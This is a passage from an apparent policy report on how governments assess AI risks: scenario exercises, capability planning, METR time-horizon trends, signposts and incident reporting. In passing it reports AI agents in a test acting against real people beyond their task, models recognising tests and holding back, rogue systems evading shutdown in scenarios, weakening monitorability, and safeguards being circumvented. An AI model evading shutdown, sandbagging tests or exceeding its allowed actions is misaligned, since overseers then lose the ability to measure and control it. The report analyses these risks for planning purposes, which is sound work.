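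Loss of control therefore appears not only in Take-Off but also in Open Frontier, where rogue systems evade shutdown and gather resources even though the scenario has the lowest score for AI capability. The Chronic Risks Analysis, which the same office helped write a year earlier, leaves loss of control out. Officials can include an unprecedented event in a scenario without having to defend a probability for it. This is an advantage of the method, but also a reason not to treat a vivid scenario as evidence that the event is likely.

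Some of the scenarios are already becoming outdated. In the two slow scenarios, the office gives software engineering, cyber security and optimisation as examples of fields in which AI outperforms experts by 2030. It adds mathematics only in the scenarios where progress continues. But according to Todd's review, AI had already solved open mathematical problems by October 2026, which suggests that mathematics belongs on the list in every scenario. Progress could still slow before 2030, but from a higher level than the office described.

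### Testing one policy against two scenarios

The office recommends that a department test a policy against all five scenarios. For each one, officials work out what would help or hinder the policy and who would gain or lose. They then decide what they would have to start, stop or change today, and which actions would be useful in more than one future. Two scenarios are enough to show the procedure.

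Suppose the health department plans to buy a single AI system to sort hospital referrals across England, on a five-year contract with an American company.

In Open Frontier, the contract soon looks expensive, because hospitals could run a cheaper open model themselves. Security is a greater problem, because criminals and foreign states frequently launch attacks using AI, and rogue systems occasionally cause outages. If every hospital depends on the same system, one successful attack stops referrals everywhere. The department would want to break up the contract and let regions use different systems.

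In Transformation Economy, the system mostly works as its operators intend, and breaking up the contract would achieve little because only two companies make the leading models. The danger is dependence, because open models lag by about 18 months, access to the best systems depends partly on a country's alliances, and the hospital staff who used to sort referrals have lost their jobs. The department would want guaranteed access, and perhaps help from diplomats in getting it.

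The two scenarios require different contracts, but some preparations would help in both. Hospitals could keep enough trained staff to sort urgent referrals by hand, practise doing so, and store the necessary records where staff can reach them during an outage. The department could also insist on the right to move its data to another supplier.

Invented figures show how officials might then decide whether to buy this backup. Suppose it costs £100 million over five years and cuts the cost of failures from £600 million to £200 million in Open Frontier, and from £100 million to £60 million in Transformation Economy. The table adds the price of the backup to the cost of the failures. "Regret" is how much more an option costs than the cheaper option in the same scenario.

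| Option | Total cost in Open Frontier | Total cost in Transformation Economy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | £600 million | £100 million | £300 million |
| Backup | £300 million | £160 million | £60 million |

A minister who wants to avoid the worst regret buys the backup, without needing a probability. Officials can also work backwards to find the probability at which the choice would change. If *p* is the chance of Open Frontier and the only alternative is Transformation Economy, the two options cost the same on average when:

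600*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 300*p* + 160(1 − *p*)

This gives *p* = 1/6, or about 17%. An adviser who puts the chance at 20% and one who puts it at 80% can therefore agree to buy the backup. An adviser who puts it at 5% would still object, but the disagreement is only about whether the chance is above 17%. That threshold also depends on the estimated harm from a failure. Hospitals are better placed than technology experts to estimate this, because they know far more about what a week without referrals would do.

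The Department of Health and Social Care ran a larger exercise with the official scenarios. According to the Government Office for Science, the department assumed high AI capability and used three scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It examined how these would affect the health and care systems, patients, staff and equality, then checked its work in interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector, among others.

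This produced scenarios that people in health care could use. But the department left out Open Frontier, in which attackers have the advantage over defenders. That was probably the wrong scenario to drop, given how highly NHS England's board ranks cyber incidents. Somebody from the NCSC might have objected, but the published account names no security body among those consulted.

### The OECD and Canadian scenarios

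Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) addressed a narrower question for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*. They varied only AI's capability, which they described with nine indicators, from language and creativity to robotics. They reviewed research, interviewed experts and extended past trends. Nine national delegations contributed, including those of Brazil, India and the United Kingdom.

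In the four scenarios, published in February 2026, AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If it slows, AI in 2030 can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days, but needs people to set them up and check important decisions. If progress continues, AI can do many professional tasks that would take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks and can revise its own strategies.

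Hobbs and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assigned no probabilities. The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of AI progress. The OECD presents the result as a baseline for analysing what might follow from that progress. The work did not test any policy, so a government that wanted to do so would have to add information about its own hospitals, adversaries and budgets.

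The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025, and events since then have narrowed the range of possible futures. In the "stalls" scenario, the best systems stay at roughly their 2025 level. The arrival of Mythos in April 2026 rules out a stall that began in 2025, at least for hacking, though one could still begin later. New data can at least eliminate some futures, so the Government Office for Science goes too far in saying that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty.

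Canada's exercise was closer to a joint assessment because security and intelligence officials met with AI researchers and people from industry. The Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet, held the one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. About 30 people attended. One observed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks", and several said it was the first time such different groups had discussed these subjects together.

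Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, explain how the organisers combined five possible speeds of AI progress, two levels of human control and three patterns of competition, which gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. They chose five for discussion:

- AI stalls but becomes more reliable and spreads widely.
- AI advances quickly but stops just short of human-level ability across the board.
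- Two or more rival companies or states control superintelligent systems, which far surpass people at nearly everything.
- A single company or state controls such a system.
- Nobody can control it.

The organisers favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments neglected them. They thought humans were highly unlikely to keep lasting control of a superintelligence, but included that scenario because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

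Participants in the "stall" group concluded that wider use of existing AI would be enough to transform national security. They linked job losses, which civilian departments usually handle, to unrest, and unrest to the greater harm that a few angry people could do with AI tools. The group whose scenario had AI stopping just short of human level worried that people would forget how to run infrastructure by hand. A joint exercise should find links like these between security and civilian evidence.

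The overall conclusion was that governments should prepare for the full range of scenarios, including superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue that even a 5% chance would make it irresponsible to have no plan. Ordinary risk scoring supports their argument, since a 5% chance over five years falls between a 3 and a 4 for likelihood in the British register, and a catastrophe of this kind would score 5 for impact.

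They divide possible responses into "no regrets" actions, such as incident monitoring and stronger cyber defences, which help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", such as an off switch for superintelligence, which matter mainly in one. But they then suggest that governments may need to pursue both groups as soon as possible, which largely defeats the purpose of sorting them. They call the cost relatively modest but don't estimate it. Some of the bets also conflict. One is to remove regulatory obstacles so that AI spreads quickly, and another is to agree international limits on how far it spreads. A government cannot fully pursue both, so it still has to decide which scenario it is more worried about.

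The British, OECD and Canadian exercises all found very rapid AI progress by 2030 plausible, but their conclusions are not independent. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised on the British scenarios, and Cass-Beggs used to run strategic foresight at the OECD. The people who write AI scenarios for governments form a small community, and another exercise by the same community would add little.

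### Planning by capability

A scenario exercise can give a department a clear picture of a crisis without showing whether the government could do anything about it. Capability-based planning instead starts from the actions the government might have to take. Defence and homeland security planners have used it for years, and in August 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried it on AI in a small pilot.

They listed 65 capabilities, defining each as something a government does to a particular target, such as cutting off the computers that a model runs on. They compared these with four kinds of scenario: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological threats and AI-assisted cyber attacks. For each kind, they looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers to three yes-or-no questions. For cyber attacks, they asked whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few actors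 had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. Eight combinations for each of the four kinds would make 32 scenarios, but they report 28 in the text and one chart covers 29.

A rater takes one capability and one scenario and answers three yes-or-no questions, which the researchers call gates:

1. **Applicable.** Does the crisis create a need for this capability?
2. **Deployable.** Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared specially?
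3. **Necessary.** Would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

The rater also gives the capability two scores from 1 to 3, one for effectiveness and one for the harm or cost of using it. Raters give their reasons before their scores.

In the earlier example of a model that has copied itself onto rented cloud computers, the power to cut off those computers is clearly applicable. It may not be deployable if no official has the legal authority to order a cloud company to act, or knows whom to call at night. It may be necessary if the model ignores every other instruction. It could be highly effective, but it could also do serious harm if the same computers serve hospitals. Raters score effectiveness and harm separately because a combined score could make a drastic measure look average.

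Timing makes the ratings harder because early action usually works better and does less harm, but a later response gives officials more time to improvise. Raters therefore divide each crisis into stages and find the first stage when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach the target. They then ask whether officials could improvise the capability before the situation got noticeably worse.

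Once the ratings exist, a government can apply whichever rule suits its priorities.

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
|---|---|
| No regret | It helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and nothing can replace it |
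| Worst case | It helps at least partly, nothing can replace it, and humanity's survival is at stake |

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. The researchers suggest that if this pattern holds, a government could start work on these capabilities before deciding how much risk to accept.

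The rules themselves may partly explain the pattern. Under four of the five, any capability that helps at least partly counts, so they would tend to favour the same ones. Under the "decisive only" rule, containing an AI system already in use came first, counting in nine of the 28 scenarios (32%), while mobilising institutions counted in one (4%). The order could change if a couple of raters drew the line between "partly" and "decisively" elsewhere.

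The raters also judged that governments would have to prepare nearly all of the 13 capabilities in advance. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, but only 36% for cyber attacks and 38% for biological threats, where existing institutions could handle part of the response. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so a government with most of them might still fail. The Cabinet Office similarly admitted in October that an incident involving AI agents would require new expertise and capabilities.

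The pilot was small, covering 364 of the 1,820 possible pairs of capability and scenario. It shows that a few people can build such a matrix and that the matrix raises useful questions, but it cannot show that the ranking is right, and the researchers say they treat the ranking as tentative. Rating every pair would take one person up to 9,100 judgements, before anyone else checked them. The ratings also assume a generally competent government and do not account for the staff and legal powers of a particular one.

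Two of the recommendations would be sensible even if every score were wrong: naming a lead institution for each kind of AI crisis, and checking in advance which contacts officials have with AI companies, other suppliers and allied regulators. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by the think tank Chatham House on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. Governments built such networks only after these crises had begun.

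### Existing capability assessments

The British government already runs an internal review, the Cabinet Office's National Capabilities Assessment, of how well it could respond to the reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 edition covered 23 response capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is now addressing "systemic findings", but has not published them.

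The description of this review does not mention AI. Some of the 23 capabilities would probably help in an AI emergency, but the review relies on worst-case scenarios from the national risk process, which publicly lists no acute AI risk. If nobody has written a scenario in which officials must contain a runaway AI agent, the reviewers have no reason to ask whether officials could do it. Mengesha and colleagues see the review as Britain's only existing way to prepare for an acute AI crisis. It could serve that purpose fairly easily if the Cabinet Office added two or three scenarios for such a crisis and asked AISI to help judge the results.

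Officials are also assessing the capabilities of local emergency planners. They began in September 2024 with areas including evacuation and shelter, and have since covered cyber incidents, telecoms failures and the loss of water supplies. The Cabinet Office says this has revealed gaps between local and national plans. Local plans for an AI failure that stopped a region's ambulances would need the same kind of check, because local staff would have to manage without the system if a minister ordered it offline.

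The United States did something similar on a large scale in the 2000s. Officials wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, worked out what the country would need to respond to them, and set this out in the Target Capabilities List of September 2007. Like the pilot, the list connected imagined events to practical abilities, which neither a risk score nor a description of the world in 2030 does. But 12 of the 15 scenarios were about terrorism, and they kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

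### Bias, budgets and unused exercises

Even if planners leave out probabilities and give every scenario equal weight, the mix of scenarios favors some capabilities over others and can decide the result. Twelve of the 15 scenarios on the American list involve terrorism, so a capability that helps only against terrorism counts in 80% of them. One that helps in all three of the other emergencies, but not against terrorism, counts in 20%, however often those emergencies happen.

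Mengesha and colleagues accept this, but argue that planners can at least declare their choices in advance and cover every combination of them. That makes the bias easier to see but does not remove it. For instance, when more than one scenario fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe one. They also found that most of their scenarios fitted Take-Off much better than Slow Burn.

Bias can enter during the discussion too. In Ottawa, participants who imagined China as the only country with superintelligence identified no benefits, while those who imagined the United States as the only one debated whether it might solve many of the world's problems. Canada is an American ally and has reasons to see the two countries differently, but a group that can find nothing on one side of the argument has probably stopped testing the scenario. Having people with different loyalties and professions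 choose the scenarios would help more than adding scenarios.

Finance ministries object that they can't use five scenarios without likelihoods to decide how much to spend on flood walls, vaccines and AI experts. Planners can reply that many useful preparations are cheap or would be worth their cost for other emergencies alone, and that break-even calculations like the one for the hospital backup narrow the disagreement. These arguments justify naming a lead department or rehearsing a shutdown, but not spending billions of pounds on something that would help in only one scenario. Mengesha and colleagues concede that their ratings provide an order of priority but not a way to divide the money. For large sums, ministers will still need a range of probabilities, even a very wide one.

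Exercises can also leave plans much as they were, as Exercise Alice did before Covid-19. But the Cabinet Office says that the initial findings of the more recent Exercise PEGASUS informed the Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of March 2026.

There is less evidence of this for AI. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its first AI scenarios widely, but its account of the health department's work describes how officials adapted them and names no policy that changed as a result. The government could use the lessons of PEGASUS because it was producing a pandemic strategy. An AI exercise is more likely to matter if a minister has to make a related decision soon afterwards, such as whether to sign a contract for a hospital system.

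## How can an assessment be kept current as AI capabilities change?

The last two editions of the British National Risk Register came out 18 months apart, in January 2025 and July 2026. AI can change a great deal in that time. The evaluator METR measures models' ability by the length of the software tasks they can complete, which it calls their time horizon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months.

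METR's first estimate, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), was a much longer doubling time of about seven months. The table shows how much difference the gap between the estimates makes to a government choosing how often to revise an assessment.

| Time between editions | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
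|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |
| 24 months | 11 times | 102 times |

In early 2025, an official planning an 18-month gap between editions would have expected horizons to grow about sixfold in that time, based on the older trend. At the newer rate, that growth takes just over nine months. The rate may not have been constant between the two registers, and it may not last, but an 18-month gap now looks long, though it once seemed tolerable.

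The assessment periods are a bigger difficulty than the gap between editions. British departments look two years ahead for attacks and five years ahead for accidents. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold in two years and 100,000-fold in five. Public models already reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so in five years they would reach tasks that take one person some 1,400 working years. A department couldn't use that number to score an accident, but it also couldn't safely assume that AI in 2031 will resemble today's.

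### Why a longer horizon is not a proportional rise in risk

A time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI agent can work by itself. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and records how long they take, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

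GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but its results were uneven even on tasks near that length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cyber security, and all have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares its human testers to new hires, who lack an experienced employee's background knowledge. It found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* likewise found that the measured speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and may not extend to other fields. A department that assesses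 faulty medical advice or disinformation therefore can't assume that the 3.6-month figure applies to its work.

Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks hardly got harder for AI between two minutes and 30 minutes in length. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that test scores can usually show which of two models is better but may not show how many times better.

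Suppose, however, that the horizon were a perfect measure of hacking ability. Risk still wouldn't rise in proportion to it. Take an attack that needs 20 hours of skilled work, and assume that an agent's odds of completing it equal its horizon in hours divided by 20:

- With a horizon of 1 hour, it succeeds 5% of the time.
- With a horizon of 32 hours, it succeeds 62% of the time.
- With a horizon of 1,024 hours, it succeeds 98% of the time.

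The first 32-fold increase makes success 13 times as likely, but the second makes it only 1.6 times as likely because the agent could already do most of the work. The risk depends on whether the horizon is passing the length of an attack that somebody wants to carry out.

Attackers can also try again. If each attempt with the one-hour model had an independent 5% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success, which is about as useful to an attacker as a single attempt with the 32-hour model. But the attempts probably aren't independent. GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and repeating those would have achieved nothing.

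The growth rate of AI time horizons seems better established than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to a little over four months of progress at the current rate. An official can therefore be fairly confident that AI capabilities are growing quickly but unsure whether a particular capability has arrived.

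### Fixed cycles, rolling updates and signposts

The American intelligence agencies publish their threat assessment every year, and the law behind RAND's study of catastrophic risks calls for a new one every ten years. A fixed cycle gives departments a deadline and makes them look at every risk, including those nobody has recently worried about. It also lets them score all the risks at about the same time, which makes comparison easier. But if editions are 18 months apart, someone who opens the register halfway through the cycle is reading about AI as it was nine months earlier, and AI time horizons may have grown nearly sixfold since then. Specialists' forecasts can go out of date even faster. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote on 5 March that predictions for the end of 2026 made only seven weeks earlier already seemed much too conservative.

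Rolling updates, as in the classified British assessment, let officials change one entry without waiting for the others. But somebody has to decide that a change is due, and a busy department can keep putting this off. Some scores on the grid will also be much older than others. If the department responsible for water updated its score last month and the one responsible for hospitals did so a year ago, the difference between the two scores may only reflect when they were updated.

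Agreeing in advance on a signpost, an observable event or measurement that triggers a review, removes some of this discretion. AI companies use similar triggers. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes a shift towards "if-then" commitments, under which a company must take specified safety measures once a model reaches a defined capability. A government could use the same kind of threshold to trigger a review of its own assessments.

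Forecasters outside government have revised their judgements within days of new evidence. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought forward their dates for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers. They now all expect it in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors. A department shouldn't rewrite an emergency plan on that basis, but it could issue a provisional score within a week and have a challenge panel check it later.

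Officials can set signposts only for developments they have thought to measure. A government that relied only on signposts might have tracked hacking scores closely and missed AI agents attacking real systems during tests. The best arrangement is probably a full review every year, with signposts for the few risks that could change much sooner.

The right threshold depends on how long people need to prepare. Suppose experts think that models with a 40-hour horizon would make a certain attack much more likely, and that hospitals need nine months to strengthen their defences. At the current rate, horizons grow 5.7-fold in nine months, so the signpost should trigger at about seven hours. Waiting until models reach 40 hours would give officials strong evidence of the danger but leave hospitals no time to prepare. A hospital that needed only three months could be warned at about 22 hours and would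 get fewer false alarms.

### A signpost for attacks on water companies

The 2026 register has an entry for a cyber attack on water infrastructure. The signpost below is an invented example of how officials could keep that entry current.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Measurement | How often an AI agent completes a whole attack, without human help, on each of two simulated networks that resemble a water company's |
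| Threshold | At least three successes in ten attempts on both networks, by a model that is public or due for release within three months |
| Who is told | AISI tells the Cabinet Office's risk team, the NCSC and the lead department for water within two days; the NCSC sends water companies an unclassified notice within a week |
| What officials must review | The likelihood score, the assumption about how skilled an attacker has to be, and whether companies can run their pumps by hand |
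| Deadline | Within 30 days, the lead department changes the score or records its reasons for leaving it alone |

The second network reduces false alarms. A model with a true success rate of only 10% would still succeed at least three times in ten attempts about 7% of the time. If AISI tested 20 such models a year on one network, it would expect 1.4 false alarms. Requiring the same result on a second network reduces this to 0.1, provided that chance results on the two networks are independent. It also makes AISI more likely to miss a capable model. A model that succeeds half the time would pass the threshold on one network 95% of the time, but on both only 89% of the time.

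Recording why a score has not changed may be the most useful duty in the table. The department might have a good reason, such as that most companies keep their pumps on a separate network. The NCSC could then check whether this is true, and the next official to review the score would know what it depended on.

The signpost still has a large gap because it measures only the models. A second signpost could measure how well water companies cope without their computers. If an annual exercise showed that fewer than, say, four in five companies could supply water for three days without them, the same review would begin, even if no model had improved. The assessment would need both signposts, with AISI testing the models and water engineers running the exercise, because neither could do the other's work.

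### What each source of evidence adds

Capability evaluations give the earliest measurements that officials can repeat and compare. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems in subjects such as hacking, chemistry and biology. The UK government says the report will appear regularly and isn't meant to recommend policy, so a department can accept the measurements without also accepting a policy response. The classified American benchmark may provide similar evidence about hacking, but only to people cleared to see it.

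Test results can also stop arriving. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it tightened internet access, added live monitoring and redesigned the tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most of the work could resume. At METR's rate, time horizons grow by almost half in two months. A signpost should therefore have a rule for missing results, perhaps that officials review the score anyway if no test has taken place for three months.

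Incident reports show what happens outside the laboratory. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act sets deadlines for companies to report serious incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

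These laws mainly produce evidence after somebody has been harmed, which is late for a technology that changes this quickly. The Californian law also covers cases outside testing in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. Neither law gives British officials a right to see the reports.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a reporting regime that would also cover near misses, based partly on American regimes for aviation, nuclear power and research on dangerous organisms. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable danger. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, a company might claim that its model couldn't help a technically minded person with no security training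 to find and exploit a flaw in a realistic system. If such a person did so with the model's help, the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if no damage had been done. The agency could investigate the cause and require every relevant company to improve its precautions.

Companies would write the claims and would have a reason to keep them vague, because it is hard for any event to weaken a vague claim. Ortega's regime also covers only models that are already public and relies on the company to notice incidents, although Ortega suggests that customers might need a way to report them too. The definition would still suit a national assessment well, because each score in a risk register rests on assumptions. If the lead department listed those assumptions, an official reading an incident report could see at once which scores the incident called into question.

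Developers usually learn of a new ability first, and some now publish what they see. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI said it was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and published a second set of measurements in November. These reports are free to governments and give them a date to plan around. But OpenAI chooses what to measure and when to publish, and it competes for customers and investors.

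An independent assessor can check a company's account, within limits. Anthropic gave METR a lot of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because publishing it could speed up other developers. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, so readers know how much is missing. A civilian department reading the published version still has to take the conclusion partly on trust.

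Governments could do better here because they already handle secrets. A company could show the evidence to a small office that is cleared to see it. The office could then warn the bodies that need to act before the model's release, without passing on the details. A hospital, for example, can bring forward a security update without knowing how a model achieved its result. The arrangement would still depend on companies recognising a dangerous ability when they see it and reporting it promptly.

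The International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, adds a common starting point. The first edition, written by 96 experts, came out in January 2025, followed by shorter "key updates" that October and November and a second full edition in February 2026. Intelligence analysts and health officials can both cite the report without first clearing secret material or accepting each other's sources. But it doesn't cover which British hospitals depend on AI, and it goes out of date quickly. TechInformed's headline in early 2026 was that AI still couldn't run reliable cyber attacks from start to finish without people. By that summer, AI agents had done so. Governments need interim updates every year, and also whenever a main finding stops being true.

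### From a test score to a national risk

A model that does well in a hacking test endangers a country only if someone can get access to it and knows enough to use it, the country's defences fail, and those defences protect something important. Different bodies know about each of these conditions.

The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid expert consultation, concluded that AI is changing cyber security faster than the mechanisms society has relied on to protect digital systems. The National Academies asked the experts how attackers and defenders could each use AI, how automation would change the scale of attacks, and how AI's capacity for deception would affect people, who are a major source of cyber risk. Testing a model on a simulated network can answer only part of these questions.

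Access to an AI capability depends on who can use the model and how well its safeguards hold. A company can restrict a dangerous model to selected organisations, but this limits access only until someone steals the model or another developer matches it. Safeguards on public models have improved. According to the UK government, AISI's testers once needed only minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but several hours for a later generation, roughly a 40-fold improvement. They still got around the safeguards of every system they tested, and several hours of expert work is only a minor obstacle for a foreign intelligence service, though it is a real one for a teenager.

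Attackers' skill used to limit the number of serious attacks. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the consultation, told ASU News in *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that launching a sophisticated attack once took a fairly sophisticated attacker. To measure how much this has changed, evaluators would have to give trained and untrained people the same task and compare how much the model helped each group. Tests of an agent working alone don't provide that comparison.

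Whether an attempt works depends on the defences, and experts disagree about how well these will hold. In June, an alliance of intelligence agencies warned that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away (Regan, 2026, *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years*). Cyber security experts interviewed for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) thought that well-established security controls and policy choices could largely contain the danger. Both views could be right, because the controls help only organisations that use them. In a November letter to the Director of National Intelligence, the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) pointed out that testing and installing a fix across connected systems can take weeks or months.

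Exposure is about what the attacker can reach, and averages can hide it. Suppose that a model succeeds against 60% of hospital networks with weak defences and 5% of those with strong ones, and that 40 of 200 hospital groups are weak. An attacker who picks a target at random succeeds 16% of the time:

(0.2 × 60%) + (0.8 × 5%) = 16%

An attacker who looks for a weak target succeeds 60% of the time. If the health service strengthens half of the weak groups, a random attacker's chance of success falls from 16% to 10.5%, but the selective attacker's chance stays at 60% until hardly any weak groups are left to find. AISI could estimate the two success rates, NHS England knows which groups are weak, and intelligence analysts may know whether attackers search for weak targets. Without all three pieces of information, an official could reasonably report a risk of 16% when the true figure was 60%.

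This supports the main advice of the National Academies (2026), to raise the basic level of security across society through better software, faster responses and more sharing of threat information. In *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, the National Academies' news release for the consultation, Bliss warned that security will keep getting less attention than the release of new capabilities unless organisations have incentives to produce it. A risk assessment that assumes defences will improve should therefore name who will pay for them.

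A department could keep the chain up to date with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends such networks for decisions about AI-assisted hacking. When AISI publishes a new result, officials change one number and a computer recalculates the rest. The network can also include links between factors that simple multiplication leaves out, such as attackers' preference for weak targets. Many of the numbers would still be guesses, but officials could see which guess affected the result most and ask the body that knew most about it for a better one.

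### When tests become less informative

Keeping an assessment current depends on tests that can distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, and existing tests are becoming less able to do so. A test is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, after which further progress hardly changes the score. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours in early 2026, but Cotra reported a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current rate of growth, models would take 13 months to progress from the low end of that interval to the high end. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

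METR has since built harder tasks, but each round costs more. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works through an example with 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task requires 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million before anybody has tested a model. A government can afford that, but it would have to start early, because commissioning a new test after the old one is saturated leaves a period with no useful measurement. A signpost could therefore include a second trigger that has officials order the next test when models solve 80% of the current one.

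Models are also increasingly likely to recognise when they are being tested and to behave differently, according to the International AI Safety Report, as highlighted in Black Hat MEA's *What cyber practitioners should take from the world's biggest AI risk review*. The same report found that tests vary in quality, although companies partly rely on them to decide whether to release a model.

The possibility that a model is holding back affects low test scores much more than high ones, because completing an attack shows that a model can do it, while a failure may mean that it can't or that it held back. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability passes the test 90% of the time if it tries. A failed test should lower their estimate to 9%. If there is also a 30% chance that a capable model would hold back, the same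 failure lowers it only to 27%. Both figures could support a high likelihood score on the British scale, but only the 9% estimate would do much to reassure a minister deciding whether to let hospitals use the model.

Catching such behaviour once a model is in use has also become harder. Monitors can review what an AI agent does and stop it before it causes harm, but AISI warned in May 2026 that this oversight was likely to weaken, and it has since tracked the problem in tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch undesirable behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, so people depend on monitoring both to stop incidents and to understand them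 afterwards (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

For a national assessment, the worst consequence is that two sources of evidence could fail together. If models hide an ability in tests and monitors miss its use, AISI's scores will look reassuring and there will be few incident reports. A department that treated these sources as independent would become more confident while learning less. It should record with every incident count how easily a monitor could have caught the behaviour, and lower its confidence rating when detection becomes harder, even if the count stays at zero.

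Evidence from the civilian side is less vulnerable to this. A model can't make a hospital look better prepared by doing badly on a test. Officials can switch off the hospital's computers in an exercise to find out whether staff can treat patients for a week without them, and the answer will probably still be roughly right several months later.

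## How did national assessments respond to the jump in AI hacking ability in 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Governments had to work out what this meant for their existing assessments. The US treasury secretary met bank chiefs about the model the day it was announced, but formal assessments took months to account for it.

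### What the assessments said before April

The NCSC published Britain's main public forecast in May 2025, covering the period to 2027. It judged that fully automated advanced attacks were "unlikely" (25–35%) in that time, and that skilled attackers would have to stay involved. It expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit of AI in advanced operations in the near term. It also thought skilled criminals would very probably repurpose AI tools designed for penetration testing (authorised hacking to find weaknesses).

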